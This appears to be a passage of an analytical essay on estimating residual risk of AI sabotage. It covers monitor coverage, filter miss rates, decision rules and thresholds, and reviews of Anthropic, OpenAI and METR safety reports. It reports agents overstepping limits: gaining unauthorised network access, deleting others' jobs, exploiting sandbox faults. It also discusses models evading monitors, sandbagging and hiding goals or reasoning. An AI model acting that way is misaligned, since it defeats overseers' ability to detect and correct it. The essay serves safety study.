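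When the shares differ this much, a single average for c can be very misleading. The three-hypothesis calculation assumed that the monitor inspected half of all activity. If it inspects only 0.2% and everything else stays the same, the probability after a clean record is 6.8% for the unable model and 3.0% for the able one. Six clean months on that surface therefore provide almost no evidence about any of the three hypotheses, even about a model that makes no effort to hide.

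The formula for c also treats the gaps as random. Anthropic concedes in its report that they aren't entirely, since a model with enough awareness of its situation could in principle predict some of the uninspected agent activity. When Anthropic asked its models to guess the system's most important weaknesses, they didn't mention the ones it had in mind. This is mildly reassuring if the models answered as well as they could. But Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic also thinks its models may have a better understanding of how it oversees them than its researchers believe.

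The figures are Anthropic's own. METR reviewed the misalignment section, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the internal version of the report, so they did not audit the monitoring logs. The figures are also out of date. They describe the system as of mid-July, and by the end of August Anthropic had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its leading models as agents.

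In one incident in the report, an employee whose use of AI was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, also unmonitored, and Anthropic found out when one of them deleted a large number of other people's jobs. Anthropic believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because it has no record of what happened.

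### A filter that was not running

An assessor's value for c also assumes that the filters are switched on. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on traffic from the outside contractors who rate the models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the scale at about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of flags, so the gap left no trace in the records that reviewers normally check.

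After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 look for harmful biological content in everything the contractors had typed. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful were potentially dual-use. Because the search covered the whole period, it is much stronger evidence than a sample, but its result still depends on Sonnet 5's miss rate.

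This required no evasion. Even if m0 and q had both been zero, the classifiers would have stopped none of the 133 million exchanges. Better classifiers and better tests of evasion wouldn't have helped.

The failure should be counted in c, but assessors can only base c on the coverage they know about. Anthropic's previous risk report, published in February while the gap was open, did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic now thinks it more likely that it has other unknown gaps of this kind.

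A company can allow for this by giving some probability to an unknown outage, but it shouldn't treat that probability like ordinary sampling. In the running example, sabotage needs three steps, and the filter has a 3.6% chance of missing all three. If the filter skips a random 3% of actions, that chance rises only to 3.7%. If there is instead a 3% chance that the filter has been off the whole time without anyone knowing, it rises to 6.5%, because an outage lets all three steps through.

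### Incidents that only a later search found

Some of the early warnings that the gradual-warning argument predicts occurred in 2026, but nobody noticed them for months. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by searching about 141,000 old transcripts after a disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to look.

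Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

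As with the contractor traffic, the models were not evading anything. An outside partner had built the tests and mistakenly left them connected to the internet, while telling the models they had no access. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of such transcripts, and only after the fact, so its record for these tests looked clean from January to July. Incidents that no model was hiding went unnoticed for six months, so a developer that relies on the absence of warnings first needs to show that it would have seen any.

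### What deployment data can improve

A developer can make its record more informative by planting known cases in real traffic and counting how many reach a human reviewer. In Anthropic's test, the second stage passed on four of the five planted transcripts, but with so small a sample, the 95% lower confidence limit on the share it passes on is only 34%. To show with the same confidence that its system catches more than 90% of planted cases, a developer needs at least 29 cases in a row without a miss.

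Planted cases test coverage and the filter together, so they can reveal an outage. Suppose the company plants one case a week on every surface and normally catches 80% of them. Three misses in a row on one surface would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, so the company would know within about three weeks that something was wrong, whereas the contractor gap lasted eleven months. But planted cases can't reveal much about q unless they come from a model at least as good at evasion as the one in use.

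Running a better monitor over old transcripts can provide evidence about evasion, because a model that evaded the old monitor can't change those transcripts to evade the new one. Suppose the company's new monitor would catch 40% of an able model's attempts, up from 5%, and it finds nothing in the half of the activity that the old one inspected. If the catches are independent, the probability of an able model falls from 2.0% to about 0.04%. If there is instead a 40% chance that the new monitor can detect the model's method and a 60% chance that it can't, the probability falls only to 1.2%. The true figure is probably between the two, but even a fall to 1.2% is larger than the company would get from another few clean months with the old monitor.

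*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation for safety right after responding. Since June, the method has revealed large-scale misuse by people that Anthropic's other methods had missed. It flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a 1% false-alarm rate. These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't account for anything that both miss. Self-assessment is also an odd choice of monitoring method if the worry is that the model is misaligned.

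The developer can re-score past activity only if it has kept the transcripts. The new monitor can then also score activity that the old one never sampled, which raises the coverage c retroactively.

Near misses are the other useful source, since they are more common than serious harm. When Anthropic ran monitors over its recent internal tests, it found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment in which tests run. It did find several faults in the sandboxes' configuration that models had used without compromising anything outside. Counts like these can help a company estimate how often its models cross a boundary when they can, and how often its safeguards have gaps.

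But a near miss is counted only if somebody recognises it. In a letter to Anthropic, the US congressman Casar notes that, by OpenAI's own account, one of its teams saw its models communicating without authorisation in late May and nobody escalated it. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid flags on faulty training environments as false alarms. A falling count could also mean either that models are misbehaving less or that people are noticing less. A company can partly tell these apart by comparing the count with the share of planted cases it catches. If near misses become rarer while that share holds steady, ordinary misbehaviour has probably declined. If both fall, the monitoring has probably got worse.

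## Comparing residual risk with a threshold

Suppose the company will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious sabotage per year. This limit is invented, as are the other inputs, which are unchanged: a 1% chance of an attempt, miss rates of 2% and 90%, and a 50% chance that a missed attempt causes the harm. With q at 5%, the expected risk is 0.32 in 1,000, about a third of the limit, so the model passes.

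That figure averages two cases. There is a 95% chance that the model can't evade the filter, and the risk is then 0.1 in 1,000, a tenth of the company's limit. There is a 5% chance that it can, and the risk is then 0.01 × 0.90 × 0.5, or 4.5 in 1,000, which is 4.5 times the limit.

### The break-even value of q

The company can work backwards from the limit to the highest q it can accept. Dividing the limit by the other two factors gives the highest acceptable miss probability:

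0.001 / (0.01 × 0.5) = 20%

The mixture formula then gives the q that produces it:

(1 − q) × 0.02 + q × 0.90 = 0.20, so q = 0.18 / 0.88 ≈ 20.5%

This is the break-even q. The assessors don't have to agree on whether q is 3% or 12%, because the model passes either way. Even if they can say only that q is between 1% and 20%, the model still passes, because the risk at 20% is 0.98 in 1,000.

Assessors can use the break-even value of q to turn a technical dispute into a decision, as in the earlier test of the company's model. The starting q of 30% is over the limit. The clean result lowers q to 7.9% if the detection rate is 80%, and to 20.5%, the break-even value, if the detection rate is 40%. The model therefore passes only if the assessors can defend a detection rate of at least 40%.

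The break-even q depends on the other inputs, and on some much more than others:

| Change to the example | Break-even q |
|---|---|
| None | 20.5% |
| m0 at its upper bound of 3.4% | 19.2% |
| m1 at 100% | 18.4% |
| Coverage of 95% | 15.7% |
| 2% chance of an attempt | 9.1% |
| 10% chance of an attempt if the model can evade, 0.53% if it can't | 2.1% |

The result depends heavily on the chance of an attempt, which the company knows little about, and hardly at all on the filter's measured miss rate. If the chance of an attempt is below about 0.22% a year, the model passes even if it can certainly evade the filter, and if that chance is above 10%, the model fails even if it certainly can't. In the last row, where models that can evade the filter are more likely to try, the company's q of 5% is more than twice the break-even value.

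### Three decision rules

So far the company has compared its *expected risk* with the limit. Under this rule, it benefits from anything that lowers that average, such as a better test of evasion, wider coverage or tighter restrictions on what the model can reach.

One objection to the rule is that it tolerates a known chance of being badly wrong. A company with 20 such models would pass all of them, and on average one would be 4.5 times over the limit. If the company's tests shared a flaw, such as missing a common form of sandbagging, many of the 20 could be over the limit together. A defender of the rule can answer that the expected risk already includes these cases. A thoroughly understood machine with a known risk of 0.9 in 1,000 would also pass, though it is nearly three times as likely to cause the harm as one of these models. The harm to people is the same whether the risk comes from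 chance or from not knowing how the model behaves. This answer holds if q is roughly correct, but people who want to release a model have a motive to choose a low value.

A company could instead require an *upper confidence bound* on the risk to be below the limit. If evasion is a yes-or-no ability and the other inputs are fixed, the risk has only two possible values, 0.1 and 4.5 in 1,000. The company can be 95% confident of the lower value only if q is 5% or less. The running example just passes, but if q were 6%, the 95% bound would jump from 0.1 to 4.5 in 1,000 and the model would fail.

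This rule therefore amounts to a ceiling on q, set by the choice of confidence level. At 99% confidence it would be 1% instead of 5%. A company has a strong reason to test until q drops below the ceiling, but no reason to test further or to consider how bad things would be in the remaining 5% of cases, since the bound ignores them. The jump is less abrupt if the assessors allow for several levels of ability or for uncertainty in the other inputs, but then the result depends on how they build the bound. In the earlier simulation, the 95th percentile of the risk was 1 in 1,200, which passes, while the product of the three upper bounds was 1 in 310, which doesn't.

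The most demanding option, a *robustness rule*, requires the risk to be tolerable even if the inability argument is false. The company ignores q and considers only the 4.5 in 1,000, so better tests of whether the model can evade the filter would not help it pass. It would have to cut m1 to 20%, or cut the chance that a missed attempt causes harm from 50% to 11%, perhaps by keeping backups and limiting the model's access.

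That is also the main objection to the rule. It treats a model with a q of 0.1% exactly like one with a q of 50%, so it discards good evidence along with bad. With m1 at 90%, applying the rule is close to testing whether the system would be safe with no filter at all. The company could adopt only a slightly looser limit for this case, because at 5 in 1,000 the system would pass without a filter. The rule's advantage is that a mistake about q can't make it fail.

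The rules disagree in both directions. This table gives the figure that each one compares with the limit, as a risk in 1,000 a year, so that anything above 1 fails:

| Case | Expected risk | 95% upper bound | Risk if the model can evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| q is 3% | 0.23 | 0.1 | 4.5 |
| q is 7.9% | 0.45 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| q is 25% | 1.2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| q is 3%, and an able model is ten times likelier to try | 1.4 | 0.1 | 45 |
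| q is 25%, and a missed attempt causes harm 10% of the time | 0.24 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The fourth case is the most worrying. The model would be 45 times over the limit if it could evade its filter, but it comfortably passes the upper-bound rule because the assessors are 97% sure that it can't. It fails every other rule, even though a confidence bound is usually the cautious choice.

Expected risk seems the best default when the company has good evidence for q. When q is mostly a guess and the harm would be irreversible, the robustness rule is worth using despite its drawbacks. A company could also use both, with a stricter limit on the expected risk and a looser one on the risk if the model can evade the filter.

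### How much evidence a release needs

A limit on risk does not account for what the company loses by delaying release. Kaur derives a rule that does. Its central quantity is the loss ratio, L, which is the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from needlessly delaying a safe one. For the company, "unsafe" means able to evade the filter.

1. The expected cost of releasing the model is the probability that it is unsafe times the cost of a wrong release. The expected cost of delay is the probability that it is safe times the cost of a needless delay.
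2. Releasing is the better choice when the first cost is no higher than the second. Rearranged, this means that the odds of the model being unsafe must be at most 1/L.
3. A clean test multiplies the prior odds by its likelihood ratio, the chance of a clean result from an unsafe model divided by the chance of one from a safe model.
4. The test is therefore strong enough if

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds)

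If the company thinks a wrong release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, it needs q to be below about 1%. Its prior of 30% corresponds to odds of 3 to 7, so the likelihood ratio must be at most 0.023. A test that never gives a false positive therefore needs a detection rate of at least 97.7%.

The next table repeats the calculation for other loss ratios. The last column gives the number of independent runs on a positive control that would show the required detection rate with 95% confidence, provided every run reveals the ability.

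| Loss ratio | Highest acceptable q | Detection rate needed | Control runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 | 20.5% | 40% | 4 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 76.7% | 12 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 97.7% | 127 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.8% | 1,283 |

The first row gives the company's break-even q. By setting its limit at 1 in 1,000, the company has in effect decided, perhaps without realising it, that releasing a model that can evade its filter is only about four times as bad as holding back one that can't.

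Kaur gives the example of a regulator who starts from even odds and uses a loss ratio of 100, which requires a likelihood ratio of 0.01. With a fixed list of prompts, distinguishing a harm rate of 1% from half that rate takes 915 prompts without a failure. It takes 9,204 for a rate of 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%. Three clean campaigns of the kind described earlier, with a 90% detection rate and a 10% false positive rate, would meet the same standard if they were independent.

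Assessors can easily misuse the loss ratio. The cost of a wrong release is the expected loss from it, not the loss from the worst outcome, because a model that can evade the filter may never try. If the sabotage would cost $100 million, a model that can evade the filter causes an expected loss of $450,000 a year. If a needless delay would cost the company $1 million, the loss ratio is only 0.45, and the rule would permit release with a q of up to 69%. At that q, the risk would be 3.1 in 1,000, three times the limit.

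The result is so lenient partly because the calculation counts only the company's own losses. If sabotage would also cost outsiders $100 billion, the loss ratio rises to about 450. A developer that picks its own loss ratio and prior can justify almost any amount of testing, including none, so Kaur wants developers to publish both along with the test result.

### What the company frameworks require

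The leading AI companies have published frameworks for deciding when a model is safe enough, but these contain nothing like the invented company's limit of 1 in 1,000 a year. Murray and colleagues point out that the frameworks set thresholds for a model's capabilities, which are only the source of the risk. They contrast this with the US aviation regulator, which requires failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. That is less than once in about 114,000 years of continuous flight, a much stricter limit than the invented company's.

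In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the test is whether a developer can make "a strong argument" for safety. For models with extensive access and some capacity for subterfuge, the argument must show that they will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. While the risk is merely plausible, Anthropic accepts a fairly simple case that relies heavily on the limits of the model's capabilities, and so on a low q. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects a combination of restricted access, monitoring, and evidence that the model lacks both the ability to sabotage unnoticed and the inclination to try.

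Anthropic presents these as recommendations for the whole industry. It expects to meet the recommendation on sabotage but doesn't guarantee that it will. Its firm commitments are mostly about disclosure. It must publish regular reports that analyse the risk remaining after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models being just as risky, the board and a separate trust must also approve.

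Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* were firmer. In the 2025 version, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the original policy also committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

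The original policy also required Anthropic to leave a sixfold safety buffer between the models it had tested and the point where models might become dangerous. Anthropic dropped the number in October 2024, saying that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer. Some had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, although the company thought it was unlikely to have badly underestimated the model.

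The current policy has no general rule for accounting for uncertainty about elicitation. The closest it has to one is at the threshold for automated AI research, where Anthropic wants developers to consider carefully whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence about their own safety.

OpenAI uses a different verbal standard. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bars deployment of a model with a "High" capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and a "Critical" capability requires safeguards during development too. OpenAI quantifies the harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) but not the probability it would accept. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, objects that the safeguards sections specify no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

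The framework does address two ways q can be wrong. If a model can and does sandbag, OpenAI plans to find an elicitation method that overcomes it or to use a conservative upper bound on what the model could do. If OpenAI discovers that a model with dangerous capabilities is able or inclined to undermine its safeguards, the safety argument must hold despite that. This requirement is close to the robustness rule, but it applies only after OpenAI has discovered the problem. The invented company has to account for an ability that its tests may have missed.

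OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, goes further. It treats the result of a one-time elicitation attempt as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it applies "appropriate safety margins" when deciding whether to accept the residual risk. For example, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. The framework also contains tiers for loss of control, which OpenAI calls exploratory. One criterion for the second tier, that a model reliably evades detection across several kinds of evaluation, is effectively a definition of evasion capability.

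| | Anthropic, scaling policy | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, governance framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on probability of harm | None | None | None |
| Verbal standard | "Strong argument" | Risk "sufficiently" minimised | Risk "within acceptable levels" |
| Safety margin | Sixfold buffer dropped in 2024 | Upper bound on ability if the model sandbags | "Appropriate", with no size given |
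| Uncertainty about elicitation | No general rule | Counted for sandbagging | Results count as a lower bound |

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives such documents some legal force. A company can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing the Code, and signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for risk management. OpenAI's governance framework also serves as the public summary of the framework it prepared under the Code.

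These details about the Code come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, and Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, because they used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions.

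Google DeepMind scored 20% overall and 21% on analysing and evaluating risk, where Anthropic also scored 21%. Its Frontier Safety Framework, like the others, sets thresholds for capabilities rather than risk. Stelling and colleagues credit it with covering an unusually wide range of risks, including a model's ability to reason about how to pursue its own goals, but mark it down for discretionary wording such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

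The scores measure what companies have written down, not what they do or how well they do it. They predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, but the criticism of undefined tolerances still applies to the newer documents. Stelling and colleagues argue that if a company doesn't state its tolerance, outsiders can't tell whether it relaxes the standard later. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but a standard as vague as a "strong" argument makes a violation hard to prove.

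Anthropic argues in its defence that nobody can yet specify which tests and safeguards future models will need. That is a fair reason not to fix a list of controls, but a weaker one for leaving out a limit on the risk, since the same limit could apply whatever safeguards a company chooses.

### From a break-even value to a trigger

A company that isn't ready to publish a limit can still state what would make it reverse its decision. OpenAI's governance framework similarly requires the written justification for accepting a risk to include the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. A break-even q provides such conditions. For the invented company, the justification fails if q rises above 20.5%, or if q stays at 5% and coverage falls below about 85%.

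The company should act before q reaches the break-even value, because retesting the model or adding safeguards will take time. Earlier, the assessors gave each untested version a 10% chance of gaining the ability if the last one lacked it. A q of 11.6% would then rise to 20.5% with the next version. The company could therefore set its trigger at 11.6% and require a new test before releasing any version if q is already higher than that. Unlike Anthropic's sixfold buffer, this safety margin has a reason for its size.

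With q at 7.9%, the company could release one new version without retesting. That would raise q to 17.1%, above the trigger. If the company still did not retest, a second new version would raise q to 25.4% and the risk to 1.22 in 1,000.

A test can also set off the trigger directly. In the earlier example, the model got three of 20 hidden tasks past the filter, and the assessors' average miss rate rose to about 23%. That result alone would put the model over the 20% limit.

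Once q is at 25.4%, the company has several ways to get back under the limit, and some obvious ones don't work:

- Halving the filter's ordinary miss rate lowers the risk only from 1.22 to 1.18 in 1,000.
- Adding a second filter that the same ability defeats lowers it to 1.03, still slightly too high.
- Adding a second filter that takes an unrelated ability to evade lowers it to 0.30, if the model is equally likely to have that ability.
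- Limiting the model's access so that a missed attempt causes harm 40% of the time, not 50%, lowers it to 0.97.
- Another clean test with an 80% detection rate lowers q to 6.4% and the risk to 0.38.

OpenAI acted on a trigger of this general kind in August 2026 without waiting for proof, although the capability was hacking rather than evasion. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out a Critical capability in its Astra model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, added monitoring and planned evaluations by government agencies and independent organisations. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced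 that further testing had shown that the model did meet the Critical threshold.

The early response was clearly right in this case, but "cannot rule out" is a trigger with no numerical threshold. Taken literally, it would apply to any q above zero. OpenAI's staff must have had some idea of how much doubt was too much, but an outsider can't check whether they will use the same standard next time. The company was already rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. By November it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from internal use to the public, as described in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

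A numerical trigger has its own weakness because the company controls the inputs. With q at 25.4%, the assessors could bring the risk back under the limit just by lowering their estimate of the chance of an attempt from 1% to 0.8%, and nobody could prove the new estimate wrong. Kaur recommends that developers register their decision criteria before they decide on deployment. For the invented company, that would mean fixing the limit, the prior, the assumed detection rate and the chance of an attempt before anyone sees the test results, and publicly explaining any later change.

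## How published risk reports have made the argument

The company frameworks set no numerical limit on risk, so a developer that wants to show a model is safe enough has to argue largely in words. Anthropic has published a series of these arguments since 2025, and METR has reviewed several. The arguments have much the same parts as the invented company's estimate: how likely the model is to attempt something harmful, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and whether the model could hide what it was doing.

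### From a pilot to a company-wide report

Anthropic's *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* concerns Claude Opus 4. Sabotage here means misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) rated the risk as very low but not completely negligible, and relied on three general claims:

- Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially ones that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
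- On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone tells it to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one interaction to the next.

The company then examined nine pathways to catastrophe, such as planting weaknesses in code or poisoning the training data of later models. It found the evidence most reassuring about long plans, in which the model would have to avoid detection throughout, and less reassuring about single actions. Similarly, in the running example, a model that can't evade the filter gets one action past it 2% of the time, but three in a row only once in 125,000 tries.

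Anthropic gave no number for the risk because it didn't think it understood the pathways well enough to reach a consensus estimate. It also wasn't highly confident that its tests had revealed everything Opus 4 could do, and thought better prompts might noticeably improve the model's sabotage scores.

The claim about complex tasks soon weakened. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could do many tasks that would take a human specialist hours, though not with full reliability. In April, Anthropic described the length of such tasks for Mythos Preview as "hours or days". The argument that a model isn't capable enough for sabotage doesn't hold for long when models improve this quickly, and the later reports depend more on whether the model could hide.

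In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic argues that the model has no dangerous goals that it pursues consistently, because the company's training is relatively unlikely to produce such goals, its assessment of the model found none, and the model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from that assessment. To support its case for the safeguards, Anthropic also claims that the model has limited ability to reason without writing its reasoning down and to carry out complex long-term plans. Anthropic considers its case weaker for context-dependent misalignment, in which a model pursues a dangerous goal only in some narrow set of situations.

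That month Anthropic also published its first company-wide risk report, and said it expected to issue one every three to six months. These reports cover sabotage as well as automated research and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons risk. For each area, Anthropic assesses the risk its own systems add and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices.

| Report | Main claim about what the model can't do | Pathways | Sabotage or misalignment rating |
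|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 pilot, October 2025 | Complete complex tasks reliably, or hide while doing them | 9 | Very low, not completely negligible |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Hide dangerous goals from the assessment | 8 | Very low but not negligible |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence | 6 | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| Company-wide, August 2026 | Undermine oversight (strong "covert capabilities") | 8 | Low |

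The April report covers fewer pathways. Anthropic had released Mythos Preview only to a small group of customers, so it left out harms that depend on outside use. In the report, Anthropic also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and conceded that this standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

### One kind of test behind two estimates

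Anthropic's estimate for Mythos Preview divides the risk in the same way as the simple estimate for the invented company. An alignment assessment estimates the chance that the model attempts a harmful action, and a monitoring and security assessment estimates the chance that the attempt succeeds. Anthropic calls these the two pillars of its overall estimate.

The monitoring and alignment assessments both use tests of covert capability, such as the hidden-task tests. In the monitoring assessment, the tests help to show whether the model could evade monitoring. In the alignment assessment, they help to show how far Anthropic can trust the good behaviour it has seen, because a model that can hide its goals would also look well behaved.

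The two estimates therefore aren't independent. As an earlier section explained, models that can evade a filter may be more likely to try. But even if ability and inclination were unrelated, the assessors' estimates would still be linked, because the evidence that the model won't try is weaker if the model can hide.

Suppose the invented company's assessors start with a 10% probability that the model is misaligned and will attempt sabotage this year, and their usual 5% probability that it can evade the filter. They treat these as unrelated. The company then examines the model for signs of misalignment and finds none. The examination would have exposed 95% of misaligned models that can't evade the filter, but only 10% of those that can, since the same skill helps a model pass both. (These figures are illustrative.) After the clean result, the chance of an attempt is:

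- if the model can't evade: 0.10 × 0.05 / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90) = 0.55%
- if the model can evade: 0.10 × 0.90 / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90) = 9.1%

The average is about 1%, the figure the company has been using. Multiplying it by the average miss probability gives a risk of about 1 in 2,900 a year, well within the limit of 1 in 1,000. But the assessors should treat the two cases separately, which gives a risk of about 1 in 440 a year, so the model fails.

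Anthropic describes the sources of evidence for its two pillars as "often independent", which is fair for some of them. A security control that limits what a model can reach, for example, works the same way whatever the model's goals are. But covert capability affects other evidence besides the tests that measure it directly. Anthropic also argues that earlier models with dangerous goals would have revealed them in use, and that similar training should therefore produce similarly safe models. This argument, too, assumes that the earlier models couldn't hide their goals. Anthropic gave it less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 was larger than the jumps between previous releases.

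### The August 2026 decomposition

The August report has a more formal structure. Anthropic defines misalignment as a property of individual computations inside a model. A computation is misaligned if it could influence what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has set for the model. It can count as misaligned even if nobody can observe it. The risk is the total expected catastrophic harm from such computations despite safeguards.

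Anthropic splits most of this risk by the kind of misalignment, and then splits each part into three factors:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × fraction of the harm left unmitigated

These correspond roughly to the invented company's chance of an attempt, chance of harm and miss probability. Mitigation is broader than a filter, though, because it includes noticing a pattern of attempts and responding before the damage is done. Anthropic makes these claims about the three kinds:

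| Kind of misalignment | Occurrence or expected harm | Is catastrophic harm likely to be mitigated? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |

"Pervasive" misalignment shows up across a wide range of inputs. Two further claims cover what the table leaves out: that Anthropic has considered enough pathways, and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

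thezvi calls the decomposition an accounting identity, which is true by definition but useful only to someone who can measure the factors. That undersells it a little. Even without numbers, the decomposition makes it possible to check which claims depend on which.

Most of Anthropic's other claims depend on its first, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. This claim supports the estimates of several of the three factors, though it isn't one of them. Anthropic considers severe misalignment very unlikely partly because earlier models showed no sign of it, but that is informative only if misaligned models would have shown signs. The same is true of the clean results of the alignment assessment. The case for mitigation has four steps: a model would have to make several attempts, some would fall on monitored activity, a monitor would catch at least one, and staff would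 respond. The third step fails if the model has strong covert capabilities, and the second may also fail if the model can predict which activity is unmonitored.

Anthropic acknowledges in the report that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Such dependence can raise the chance that all the claims are true. If five claims each have a 90% chance of being true and are independent, there is only a 59% chance that all five hold. If all five depend only on the same underlying fact, the chance is 90%. But they would then also fail together, like stacked filters that one ability defeats. For a safety argument, this drawback outweighs the advantage, because mitigations are supposed to protect against harm when the assessment of the model's goals is wrong.

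Anthropic supports the claim by citing its models' poor performance in tests of the component skills. According to thezvi, those skills are reasoning without writing it down, keeping a secret out of written reasoning, disguising actions and choosing when to act. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now but will become less true.

### From "very low" to "low"

Axios reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its rating of misalignment risk. According to thezvi's summary, the individual claims in Anthropic's argument still imply a very low risk, but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. The two explanations are compatible. Although the incidents weren't attempts to cause a catastrophe, some went unnoticed for months, and Anthropic's argument assumes that it would notice them.

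Raising a risk rating because of uncertainty is sound, since even a small chance that the argument is wrong can add more risk than the risk estimated in the argument.

thezvi also notices that the overall rating could hardly have been lower. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts.

How much the incidents should change the estimate depends on what caused them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, quotes the critic Nathan Calvin, who objects to a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Calvin adds that Anthropic later walked the letter back. A misconfigured test is a failure of safeguards, whereas recklessness, which Anthropic has since named as one cause, is a property of the model. Recklessness raises the chance of an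 attempt, and fixing the test environment would not change that chance.

The evidence was also incomplete. In September, Anthropic said it still planned to assess the transcripts of another incident, which the UK AI Security Institute had reported from its own testing of Mythos 5.

The rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons changed along with the one for misalignment. It had been "very low but not negligible" in February, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that it got worse after Anthropic discovered the gap in its filtering of contractors' traffic.

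### METR's reviews

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines the argument's individual steps in more detail than any other outside review. METR saw the unredacted report and an internal review, questioned staff, and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. In an earlier version of its review, METR raised 17 minor and 6 significant issues. After Anthropic revised the report, 9 minor and 3 significant issues remained, and METR agreed with the overall conclusion.

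METR agreed that Opus 4 was unreliable on highly complex tasks, but only "mostly" agreed that the model couldn't hide its reasoning and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR thought the claim about hiding didn't specify clearly enough which tasks it covered. Sabotaging an experiment without leaving evidence is hard, but hiding a misaligned goal might only require not mentioning it. METR suspected that Opus 4 could do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not expose, especially since training can discourage a model from revealing such things in its written reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 4's training probably did this to some extent. METR still considered the possibility unlikely, given experience with earlier models and the limits of this one.

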